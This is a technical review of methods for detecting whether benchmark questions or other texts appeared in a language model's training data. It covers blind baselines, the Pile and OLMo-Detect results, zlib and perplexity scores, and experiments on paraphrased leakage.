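A blind baseline can reveal such a shift. It is a classifier that uses only the text, not the model, to predict whether the text was in the training data. If the two groups differ only in exposure, it should do no better than chance.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) first tested WikiMIA by extracting every date from an excerpt and guessing "seen" if the latest was before 2023. This crude rule found 52.3% of the seen texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published method, Min-K%++, had found 43.2% using the model's probabilities. A classifier based on which words occur in the excerpt found 94.7%.

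Meeus and colleagues had the same idea independently, and the two papers appeared in the same week. Their classifier counts common words and ignores word order. They used six test sets that compare older with newer texts, training the classifier on 80% of each set and evaluating it on the rest.

| Test set | Texts | Blind AUC | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (128 tokens) | Wikipedia event pages | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
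| BookMIA | Book excerpts | 0.94 | "didn", "wasn", "upon" |
| Gutenberg (middle 80% of each book) | Out-of-copyright books | 0.89 | "colored", "mediæval" |
| ArXiv | Scientific papers | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, "prove" |
| StackMIA | Question-and-answer posts | 0.61 | "magnetic", "people", "surface" |
| ArXivMIA | Abstracts of papers | 0.60 | "training", "github" |

All six sets have a shift, but an AUC of 0.60 on abstracts is a much smaller problem than 0.99 on Wikipedia pages. These values are lower bounds, since a classifier that used word order might find differences that this one misses.

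The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to remove a shift afterwards. Meeus and colleagues had earlier chosen only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so that the seen and unseen books would be equally old. But the unseen books were added to the online library Project Gutenberg later, after its standard introductory text had changed. Das and colleagues found, for example, that links to the web version of a book had changed from ".htm" to ".html". Cutting the first and last tenth of each book removed most of this text, but the blind AUC was still 0.89.

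Das and colleagues examined eight test sets, one of them made up of image captions, and found a blind method that beat the best published result on each. Some margins were tiny, such as 79.9% against 79.6% AUC on a set of Wikipedia texts. On BookMIA the blind classifier reached 91.4%, partly by recognizing authors and characters. When no author appeared in both its training and its test texts, it reached 80.3%, below the 88.0% for Min-K%.

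The comparison matters even if the blind classifier scores lower than the published methods. If simple word counts give an AUC of 0.80 without the model, these test sets can't show how much of Min-K%'s 0.88 is due to exposure. The published methods may still have detected some memorization.

Shortening the gap between the old and new texts reduces the differences between them. Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from February 2023, the last month in OpenLLaMA's training data, with papers from March 2023. The blind AUC was only 0.53, and the membership scores were also close to chance. But papers one month apart still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term used for one conference, because GPT-4 came out on 14 March and the conference deadline was on 8 March.

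### A random split of the Pile

A random split avoids the problem. The Pile is a public training corpus with an official test set, and Pythia is a family of open models trained only on the Pile's training set. For texts taken directly from the training and test sets, Meeus and colleagues found blind AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, depending on the source.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues used this split to test five scores. They sampled texts of more than 100 words from seven of the Pile's sources and from the Pile as a whole, cut them to at most 200 words, and removed unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. The table gives the AUCs for the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

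| Source | Perplexity | Zlib ratio | Min-K% | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.582 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| Generated maths problems | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.512 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
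| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

Every AUC is below 0.6 except on GitHub, and the zlib ratio is no better than raw perplexity. Comparison with a reference model did best, but only after Duan and colleagues had tried several. Most of the other reference models performed poorly, and combining them all didn't help. Smaller Pythia models generally gave slightly lower AUCs.

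The GitHub result is probably an artefact of the filter. Code files share so much text that, on average, 76.9% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen file also occur in the Pile's training data. The filter removes files with heavy overlap, so it discards typical code and leaves unusual files. Meeus and colleagues found a blind AUC on GitHub of 0.51 for the original split and 0.68 after filtering, almost as high as the zlib ratio's 0.69.

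Duan and colleagues then deliberately made the test unfair by changing how they selected the unseen pages. The model was the same, and all the pages still came from Wikipedia. In one version, at most 20% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen page could occur in the training data. In another, the unseen pages dated from August 2023 or later, more than three years after the newest seen pages.

| Score | Random unseen pages | Unseen pages with little overlap | Newer unseen pages |
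|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

The scores are higher in the second and third columns because the unseen pages there were less like the model's training data, not because the model had memorized more. Min-K% scored 0.719 on newer pages, close to the 0.74 that had made it look promising on WikiMIA. Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original experiment, though, so they can't attribute its whole result to the difference in dates.

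The zlib ratio rose least on the newer pages, perhaps because unfamiliar names and numbers also make a text harder for zlib to compress. Dividing the loss by a larger compressed size would then cancel some of its increase.

Newer methods didn't do much better on the random split. Meeus and colleagues tested eleven scores, five of them recent, on six of the Pile's sources with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They left out GitHub because of the shift. The zlib ratio's AUC ranged from 0.486 to 0.524 and perplexity's from 0.484 to 0.525. No method's AUC exceeded 0.54 on any source, including methods whose creators had reported large improvements on WikiMIA.

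### How repetition and timing affect detection

The weak results on the Pile could mean that the scores are poor or that the models retained little information about most texts. Duan and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by testing Pythia at different points in training. The AUC started near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand steps, and then gradually declined as the model trained on more data. This pattern fits the limited capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

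Another test used models that had trained on parts of a web corpus for different numbers of passes. The AUC increased roughly in proportion to the number of passes. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the AUC, and texts from the most recent training steps were noticeably easier to detect than texts from earlier steps.

Repetition alone may leave only a weak signal. A team led by Meeus planted artificial passages, called copyright traps, in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated the passages with another model, Llama 2, and kept some out of the training data as unseen texts. Meeus and colleagues later tested the membership scores on 500 planted and 500 unseen passages.

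| Score | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.514 | 0.537 | 0.569 |
| Min-K% | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| Ratio to Llama 2 | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |

Even when the training data contained 1,000 copies of a passage, the zlib ratio ranked it above an unseen one only 57% of the time, not much more than a blind classifier's 54%. The comparison with Llama 2 worked better, but Llama 2 had written the passages, which gave that method an unusual advantage. The passages were also less predictable than natural text, so these numbers don't directly apply to test questions.

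### Checkpoints and stronger attacks

Few developers hold back a random test set as the Pile's creators did. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the unseen texts from the training data itself. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the data came in random order, texts from before and after a checkpoint have the same distribution, but the checkpoint was trained only on the earlier ones. Any open model with published data and checkpoints can therefore serve as a test case. Wang and colleagues use this approach to test about half a dozen published methods on Pythia and OLMo models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

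This design removes the shift in date and style without any filtering, but its results depend on which earlier texts the researcher picks, because the model retains recent ones better. It also applies only while the mixture of training data stays the same. If a developer changes the mixture for a later stage, texts from before and after the change are not comparable.

Better attacks could also improve on the results from the Pile. In the strongest known attacks, a researcher trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that text are closer to the audited model's. Duan and colleagues consider this often impractical for language models because of the cost of training so many copies. Hayes and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* that the AUC of these attacks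 does not rise steadily with model size.

### How OLMo-Detect matches its texts

The most thorough test so far is OLMo-Detect (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026). It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters whose developers published all the training data. The test covers three stages of training: pre-training on 4 to 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages; a shorter mid-training stage on selected high-quality text; and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

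Shi, Xiang and colleagues first collected unseen texts from the same nine sources as the training data. Some came from official test sets, and others came from parts of a source that OLMo 2's developers had not used. This second group could have differed in quality from the seen texts, because the developers had often left texts out for being worse. They had kept only web pages that scored at least 0.01811 on an automatic quality rating. Shi, Xiang and colleagues therefore took unseen pages from just below that threshold and seen pages from just above it.

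Next, they removed supposedly unseen texts that were partly in the training data. They indexed the complete training data of each model and looked up every 13-token sequence from each candidate text. If the index contained 20% or more of these sequences, they discarded the text. In the remaining texts, an average of 5.3% of the sequences occurred in the training data. Duan and colleagues had discarded only texts with more than 80% overlap.

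A strict filter like this caused a shift on the Pile, because the unseen texts became unusual. OLMo-Detect corrects for this by then choosing seen texts that match the unseen ones. A program starts with a random set of seen texts and swaps one text at a time, for 10 million steps. It mostly keeps swaps that bring the vocabulary and, where known, the dates closer to those of the unseen texts. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that make the match slightly worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre set. Both groups must have the same number of texts and almost the same total length. For academic papers, the two groups' average dates ended up one day apart.

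Each source has about 217,000 tokens each of seen and unseen text, with between 110 and 1,040 texts in each group. A blind classifier based on word counts had an average AUC of 0.50 and was within 0.02 of that on every source. Small differences between the groups could remain, because some sources have only a hundred or so texts for a classifier to learn from. Word counts also can't show whether a text contains common phrases. The filter removed unseen texts with many phrases from the training data, but the seen texts could still contain phrases that occur in thousands of other documents. The model might find those seen texts easier to predict for that reason, which would slightly inflate the scores.

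### The zlib ratio comes first, with 0.68

Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 15 scores that need no labelled examples. The table gives AUCs for eight of them, averaged over the four model sizes.

| Score | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib ratio | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DC-PDD | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
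| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Lowercase ratio | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neighbours | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| ReCaLL | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The zlib ratio had the highest average by a small margin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for DC-PDD. DC-PDD was slightly better on pre-training text. The zlib ratio has the practical advantage of needing no tuning. For DC-PDD, the researchers used labelled examples to choose the limit on each token's contribution, and the best value was 0.001 for the 1B model and 0.2 for the 7B model.

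An average of 0.68 is still low for judging single questions. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the zlib ratio found 28% of the seen texts. Shi, Xiang and colleagues also considered only methods that need no other language model, so they left out reference models, which did best on most of the Pile. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that zlib works better than a well-chosen reference model.

Min-K%++ had been the best published method on WikiMIA, with an AUC of 0.84, but it did worse than the simpler Min-K% on OLMo-Detect. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suggest that when Min-K%++ compares each token with its alternatives, it removes part of the evidence for exposure along with the effect of difficulty.

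ReCaLL, which puts unseen texts in front of the item being tested, had an AUC of 0.10 on one set of maths questions. This means that in about 90% of pairs of one seen and one unseen question, it ranked the unseen one as more likely to have been seen. The questions and answers share a strict format, so the unseen texts acted as worked examples and made the seen items even easier to predict, instead of disrupting the model's memory of them.

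Training detectors on labelled examples helped little. The best trained detector, a classifier that combines several patterns in how the loss changes from token to token, also had an AUC of 0.68. When the researchers trained it on eight of the sources and tested it on the ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61. A detector trained on Wikipedia pages may therefore work less well on exam questions.

Leakage was easier to detect in larger models, up to a point. The zlib ratio's average AUC rose from 0.63 for the 1B model to 0.72 for the 32B model, but the average AUC across all scores rose only from 0.60 to 0.61 between 13B and 32B.

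### Why GSM8K is so much easier

The zlib ratio scored well above these averages on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems and the most relevant case for benchmarks. Its AUC was 0.89 with the 7B model and 0.99 with the 32B model. With OLMo 3, the next generation, it reached 0.98 and 1.00. The pre-training average, which covers web pages, academic papers, code and web pages about maths, was only 0.59.

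GSM8K has an official training split, which developers may use freely, and a test split for measuring the result. OLMo 2's developers deliberately included the training split in mid-training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues used questions from it as seen items. For unseen items they used the test split, except for 200 questions that the developers had used to evaluate the model during development. Filtering left 1,040 of the remaining 1,119 questions. The blind AUC was 0.52.

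An audit needs far more items when the AUC is 0.59 than when it is 0.89. Suppose 10% of a benchmark leaked and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The formula from Shihab and colleagues then gives about 6,000 items for an AUC of 0.59, more than most benchmarks have, and about 200 for an AUC of 0.89, which many benchmarks have.

Other sets of purpose-built maths problems also stood out. The next table averages the AUCs of the eight most effective methods, including the zlib ratio, over all model sizes. The last column gives the average number of copies of each seen text in the training data. The two sets marked "with examples" come from post-training, where a few solved problems precede each question.

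| Texts | Average AUC | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with examples | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 6.00 |
| MATH with examples | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Web pages | 0.62 | 9.00 |
| Maths questions from Stack Exchange | 0.61 | 6.00 |
| Programming questions from Stack Overflow | 0.61 | 6.00 |
| Web pages about maths | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Subject matter can't explain the difference, because forum questions and web pages about maths were about as hard to detect as other texts. The number of exact copies can't explain it either, and neither can timing alone. GSM8K and the forum questions each had six copies and were part of the same training stage, but the AUC was 0.88 for GSM8K and 0.61 for the forum questions.

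The figure of six copies is an average over model sizes. Based on the composition of the training data, the count for GSM8K is 1 for the 1B model, 3 for the 7B model and 10 for each of the two larger models. The 7B model's three copies went to three separate training runs, whose weights the developers then averaged, so each run included the GSM8K data once. The increase in AUC from 7 to 32 billion parameters may therefore be partly due to more repetition rather than model size.

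The count of 1.25 for "GSM8K with examples" is also misleading because it includes only post-training, and the model had already been trained on questions from the same training split in mid-training. This type of post-training rewards the model for correct answers and doesn't train it to predict the questions, so most of the signal in the questions probably comes from mid-training. That would explain why the two GSM8K results are so similar.

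Reworded copies are probably part of the explanation. The mid-training data also included MetaMath, whose creators made new problems by rewriting the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. The part that OLMo 2's developers used has about 30 times as many tokens as the GSM8K training split. A seen question could therefore have many reworded versions in the training data that a count of exact copies would miss, while a question from the test split had none made from it. Meeus and colleagues cite research suggesting that near-copies make a seen text easier to detect. Testing this explanation would require training a model on GSM8K without the rewritten questions.

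Leakage may also be easier to detect in GSM8K because its questions have similar lengths, vocabulary and difficulty, so a model's code lengths for unseen questions should not vary much. Code lengths for web pages should vary more, because the pages range from lists of links to poetry. Suppose exposure saves 0.3 bits per token on both kinds of text. If code lengths for unseen questions have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits per token, the AUC is 0.76. If the standard deviation for unseen web pages is 1.2 bits per token, the same saving gives an AUC of only 0.57. A score would then work better on GSM8K even if the model had memorized the questions no more strongly than the web pages.

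If the uniformity of the questions explains the GSM8K result, auditors might expect similar results on most other benchmarks, which also consist of purpose-built questions in a fixed format. If rewritten questions helped, the method may work less well on a test question that leaked through one web page, because the training data wouldn't include rewritten versions of it. The GSM8K result is therefore strongest as evidence for cases where a developer trained on a benchmark, or on material derived from it, late in training. It also covers only maths, and OLMo-Detect has no comparable results for multiple-choice exams, reading comprehension or programming benchmarks.

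The main patterns hold beyond OLMo. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found three other small models whose training data included some of the same web pages or maths pages. The five best scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64 on these models, within 0.04 of their values on OLMo 2 models of similar size. None of the three allowed another test on GSM8K.

### When the comparison texts don't match

Shi, Xiang and colleagues made a second version of OLMo-Detect without the matching. They kept the unseen texts but chose seen texts at random, fixing only their number and total length. This version covers seven of the nine sources. They left out the two with purpose-built maths problems because random selection gave almost the same vocabulary as matching.

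The largest changes were mostly in pre-training text. For web pages about maths, the average date of the seen texts moved from 2019 to 2011, and their vocabulary became less similar to that of the unseen texts. Perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29, as expected from the tests with old and new Wikipedia pages. The zlib ratio's AUC fell by 0.31, from slightly above chance to far below it, so an auditor using it would have mistaken the unseen pages for the seen ones.

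Both scores start from the same model's loss on the same texts, so they must move in opposite directions because of the division by zlib size. Length is one possible reason, because the ratio that uses mean loss is lower for longer texts. Even when the total length of each group is fixed, one group can have many short pages and a few very long ones. Pages with many formulas may also compress differently from ordinary prose.

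No score was reliable under these conditions. Each changed significantly on at least three of the seven sources, by up to 0.42. The direction of the change was also hard to predict, since the zlib ratio improved on two sources and got worse on two others. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for mismatched texts.

This problem is serious for audits of closed models, because usually the only questions certain to be unseen are those written after the model's release. Comparing a benchmark from 2021 with questions from 2026 repeats the design of WikiMIA. The auditor can at least train a blind classifier on the two sets first. A difference in zlib ratios isn't good evidence of leakage if the classifier can tell the sets apart. If it can't, the comparison is more credible, but differences that word counts don't capture may still affect the language model's output.

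## Experiments with paraphrased leakage

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers scored the same wording that the model had trained on. Benchmark questions can also leak as paraphrases. A model can learn the answer from a paraphrase without getting much better at predicting the original wording, and most compression-based methods measure how well the model predicts that wording.

### One question in two wordings

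Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question, whose answer is 16:

> A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres every minute. How many minutes does the pump need to empty the tank?

The training data contain only the following version, with the same answer:

> Someone drains a full 240-litre cistern at a rate of 15 litres per minute. After how long is it dry?

After enough training on the cistern question, a model may answer the tank question without dividing 240 by 15, because it has learned to associate those numbers and an emptying container with 16. A likelihood score may not detect this, because it depends on the exact tokens of the tank question, while training on the cistern question mostly raises the probability of other tokens, such as "cistern" after "240-litre".

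Suppose the tank question has 30 tokens and takes 90 bits to encode under a model that has seen neither version. Training on the tank question might reduce this to 30 bits, while training on the cistern question might reduce it only to 84. The six-bit reduction would probably come from "240" and "15", which are hard to guess and occur in both versions. A model slightly better at maths problems could achieve the same reduction without any leak.

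Compression distances also depend on shared wording. The longest string the two versions share is "15 litres" with the spaces around it, only 11 of the tank question's 127 characters, so the distance stays high. A search for shared runs of 10 or 13 words finds no matches.

### Which version to train on and which to score

Researchers can study paraphrased leakage in two ways. They can train a model on paraphrases and score the original texts, which imitates a real audit, where the auditor has the original benchmark but the training data contain a reworded version. They can also train on the originals and score paraphrases. This tests whether a score responds to meaning or only to wording, but few real audits would be set up this way.

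Experiments that score paraphrases also need to compare paraphrases of seen texts with paraphrases of unseen ones. Text that a language model has reworded differs in style from the human original, so it may be easier or harder for the audited model to predict, regardless of whether that model trained on the original. Experiments that train on paraphrases don't need this control, because all the texts they score are originals.

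### Benchmark scores after training on rephrased questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that reworded questions can inflate benchmark scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, they had a strong language model rephrase the test questions of three benchmarks. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the rephrased questions and tested the models on the originals.

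| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

These scores put models with 13 billion parameters level with GPT-4, a far larger model that was the leading one at the time. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, for example. The comparison with the original models probably understates the gain on MMLU and GSM8K, because those models had five worked examples in the prompt and the retrained ones had none.

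Training on translated test questions and solutions also raised scores. After training on MMLU questions and answer options in Chinese, the 13B model scored 80.9% on the English originals. Training on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C had a smaller effect, raising CodeLlama 13B's score from 36.0% to 48.2%, but training on versions in five programming languages raised it to 67.1%.

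Yang and colleagues then tested whether common filters could catch the rephrased items. For each of three MMLU subjects, they made 200 pairs of texts, half matching a question with its rephrased version and half unrelated. A filter that looks for shared runs of ten words caught none of the rephrased questions, in English or Chinese, and it did no better on HumanEval. It failed completely partly because the researchers had run an overlap check on each new version and generated another if the check found a match. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can evade the filter on purpose, but it doesn't measure how often an accidental paraphrase would escape it.

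A slower filter worked much better. It used embeddings to find the training texts most similar to each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether any was a paraphrase of it. Its F1 scores on the English MMLU paraphrases were 0.94 to 0.97.

Yang and colleagues used this filter to find reworded test questions in real training sets. MathInstruct, a collection for teaching models maths, contained versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions. MATH's own training set contained versions of 79 test questions. In one pair, the first question asks how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11, and the second asks how many are divisible by 11. CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset that an OpenAI model generated, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems, although nobody appears to have put them there deliberately.

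The size of the score gains reflects unusually heavy exposure to the test set. For MMLU, the models made 16 passes over rephrased versions of it, whereas a stray paraphrase in a web crawl might occur once among trillions of tokens. The experiments measured accuracy and how well filters worked, but not code lengths, so they don't show whether perplexity or the zlib ratio would have revealed the leak.

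### Scoring paraphrases of seen texts

Duan and colleagues tested likelihood scores on paraphrases in an appendix to their study of the Pile. They asked GPT-4 to reword texts from the model's training data in a different style, keeping the details and approximate length. For each score, they set a cut-off that flagged 10% of ordinary unseen texts, then counted how many paraphrases it flagged.

| Source | Perplexity | Reference model |
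|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Hacker News discussions | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Both scores therefore classed at least 98% of the paraphrases as unseen. Stricter cut-offs, which flagged 1% or 5% of unseen texts, detected even fewer paraphrases.

This is weak evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, because there was hardly any signal in the original texts. On these three sources, perplexity's AUC for the originals was only about 0.52, even with the largest model, so a cut-off that flags 10% of unseen texts would flag little more than 10% of the seen originals. Losing the signal alone also can't explain why the paraphrases were flagged less often than unseen texts.

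The rewording itself probably made the texts harder to predict. The texts with the lowest perplexity tend to be formulaic, and a new style disrupts the formulaic wording. For Hacker News, the instructions to GPT-4 also specified a different layout for the comments. Paraphrases of unseen texts might have scored just as low, but Duan and colleagues didn't include any for comparison.

Smaller edits had a similar effect. When 5% of the tokens in training texts were replaced with plausible alternatives, the same cut-off flagged 2.3 to 2.5% of the edited texts by perplexity and 4.0 to 8.2% by comparison with a reference model. The comparison may have done better because the reference model also gave the replacement words low probability, which offset part of their effect on the score.

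An auditor should therefore score a benchmark's exact published wording, including punctuation and layout. Otherwise, even a verbatim leak could look like unseen text.

### Scoring the originals after training on paraphrases

The most detailed experiment with the more realistic design is in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether a developer could hide the use of a text by rewording it before training. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with three billion parameters, for three passes over texts from five sources in the Pile. Some copies trained on the originals and others on paraphrases. The researchers then scored the originals and unseen texts from the same sources.

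Three language models paraphrased the prose and left headings, citations and code unchanged. A program then picked the version that best combined similar meaning with little shared wording. Before fine-tuning, all the scores were close to chance, and a classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.53. Any clear separation after fine-tuning must therefore come from the fine-tuning itself.

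The table gives the AUCs after fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Source | Zlib ratio, trained on originals | Zlib ratio, trained on paraphrases | Reference ratio, trained on originals | Reference ratio, trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
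| Web pages | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Medical papers | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Training on paraphrases reduced the zlib ratio's advantage over chance by about half to two thirds. The reference ratio, which uses OpenLLaMA-7B as the reference model, also lost much of its advantage, but on all five sources it still detected paraphrased leakage at least slightly better than the zlib ratio detected verbatim leakage. The loss was more severe for identifying individual texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reference ratio detected 18.5% of the seen web pages after training on the originals and 3.4% after training on paraphrases.

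### How much the models learned from the paraphrases

The weaker signal from paraphrases would matter less if the models had also learned less from them. Ertan and colleagues therefore had the LoRA models answer 325 questions per source, and a panel of three language models graded the answers out of 100. The average score was about 47 before fine-tuning, 50 after training on the originals and 53 after training on the paraphrases. By this measure, paraphrasing hid part of the evidence without reducing what the models learned.

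However, this measure is weak. Training on the originals raised the average by only about three points, so the questions barely measured what the model had learned from them. Some questions tested whether the model could recognize a topic or continue a passage in the right style, not whether it knew particular facts. The result also varied by source. On web pages, where the reference ratio lost the most, the grade was 51.6 after training on the originals and 49.4 after training on the paraphrases. The accuracy gains in the 2023 experiments are more direct evidence that reworded questions can teach the answers.

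### Full fine-tuning leaves a stronger trace

Ertan and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. After training on the originals, the zlib ratio and the reference ratio now both had AUCs of practically 1.00 on every source. After training on paraphrases, the zlib ratio still reached 0.91 on scientific papers and 0.87 on web pages, and the reference ratio reached 0.99 and 0.97. The average over eight scores, including weaker ones such as Min-K%, ranged from 0.79 to 0.86 across sources.

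Paraphrasing still made individual texts harder to identify. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the zlib ratio found all of the seen scientific papers after training on the originals but only 43% after training on paraphrases. The reference ratio found 89%.

Part of the remaining signal came from details that the paraphrases had kept. In a further condition, the researchers also removed the unchanged headings and other structure and replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders. The average AUC under full fine-tuning then fell to between 0.63 and 0.73. Removing names, numbers and dates from the originals without rewording them hardly reduced detection, and the zlib ratio still had an AUC of at least 0.99 on every source. The scores therefore didn't need those details when the wording was intact, but the details and the structure probably provided much of the signal that remained after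 paraphrasing.

These traces are hard to remove from benchmark questions. A paraphrase of the tank question must keep 240 and 15, and a paraphrase of a history question must keep the names, or the answer changes. A useful paraphrase therefore usually keeps some rare tokens, although a short question has only a few of them.

The study also casts doubt on an earlier claim that SOFT, a 2025 method that paraphrases only the training texts most at risk of detection, can reduce detection to chance. Ertan and colleagues found that SOFT's published code didn't save the fine-tuned weights properly, so the detection tests ran on the base model, which had never trained on the texts. After they corrected the code, SOFT weakened the signal less than paraphrasing all the texts did.

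### Planted SQuAD questions

The copyright study used papers, articles and discussions, which are longer than most test questions, while Shihab and colleagues planted benchmark items. They continued training Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on ordinary text from the Pile mixed with four copies of each of 200 SQuAD items. They held back another 200 items for comparison and appear to have scored the original questions in every condition.

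For each leaky model, they also trained a clean twin on the same background text, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the planted items. They measured the gap in average loss between planted and held-back items in the leaky model, then subtracted the same gap in the clean twin. This removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the two sets. The table gives the results in standard deviations, averaged over five pairs of models. The last column converts each signal into an AUC, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

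| What the training data contained | Signal | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased question with the same answer | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Question and answer with the words shuffled | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | 0.50 |

The paraphrases kept about 70% of the signal, so paraphrased leakage is harder to detect than exact copies, but still possible to detect. If a tenth of a benchmark had leaked, the number of items needed to detect it, by the same study's sample-size formula, would be about 610 for exact copies, 1,260 for paraphrases and 3,190 for shuffled words.

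The shuffled questions contain the original words but few of the original phrases. A model that trains on them can learn which words occur together, such as a surname and the name of a battle, and that alone makes the original question easier to predict. A paraphrase that keeps some of the vocabulary can have the same effect.

Answers planted without their questions left no measurable trace. The signal was 0.19, but the clean twins showed the same gap, so the planted answers did not cause it. An auditor without a clean twin could have mistaken the gap for leakage. Failing to detect leaked answers is also a practical problem, because a list of them might still help a model on a test.

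The ranking of the four conditions is less certain than it appears in the table. In all five pairs of models, exact copies gave a stronger signal than paraphrases, which gave a stronger signal than shuffled words. However, with only five pairs, each difference between neighbouring conditions has a p-value of 0.094 after correction for three comparisons, above the usual limit of 0.05. The amounts of planted text also differed, since only 138 of the 200 questions had a paraphrase that passed the quality checks. In two of the five runs with paraphrases, the audit's false-positive rate exceeded the 7% limit the researchers had set.

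Shihab and colleagues measured the average loss per token and don't give the same comparison for the zlib ratio. The experiment covers one very small model, one benchmark and one number of copies. Larger models memorize more from the same exposure, but their training data usually contains far more other text, so the signal in a commercial model could be stronger or weaker.

### Why the results differ

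Almost all of Duan and colleagues' paraphrases looked unseen, while the planted SQuAD paraphrases kept most of their signal. These results don't conflict, because Duan and colleagues scored the paraphrases and the SQuAD experiment apparently scored the originals.

The two experiments that trained on paraphrases are easier to compare. Under the same bell-curve assumption, paraphrases in the LoRA experiment produced between a third and just over half of the standardized average-loss signal that exact copies did, depending on the source. In the SQuAD experiment, they produced about 70%. Differences in overlap, repetition and training method could explain this moderate gap.

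The experiments differ most obviously in how much wording the paraphrases share with the originals. For SQuAD, a small language model reworded the questions. To pass the checks, a paraphrase could share up to 60% of its distinct words with the original and had to keep the answer word for word. The copyright study instead used paraphrases chosen to share as little wording as possible. Its combined measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged about 0.34 for reworded passages from scientific papers and 0.20 for those from Hacker News.

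But overlap in the reworded passages doesn't fully predict detectability. Hacker News had the least overlap of the five sources, yet after full fine-tuning on paraphrases it had the highest AUC for the zlib ratio, 0.96, possibly because the paraphrases left titles, usernames and links unchanged. These are hard for a model to predict unless it has seen them.

The effect of the training method is clearer, because the copyright study varied the method while keeping the texts and paraphrases the same. On scientific papers, the zlib ratio's AUC after training on paraphrases was 0.60 with LoRA and 0.91 with full fine-tuning. A developer who fully fine-tunes a model on a small set of reworded questions could therefore leave clear evidence in the code lengths of the originals. The models trained for 16 passes over rephrased MMLU questions might well have been easy to detect, although nobody scored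 them this way.

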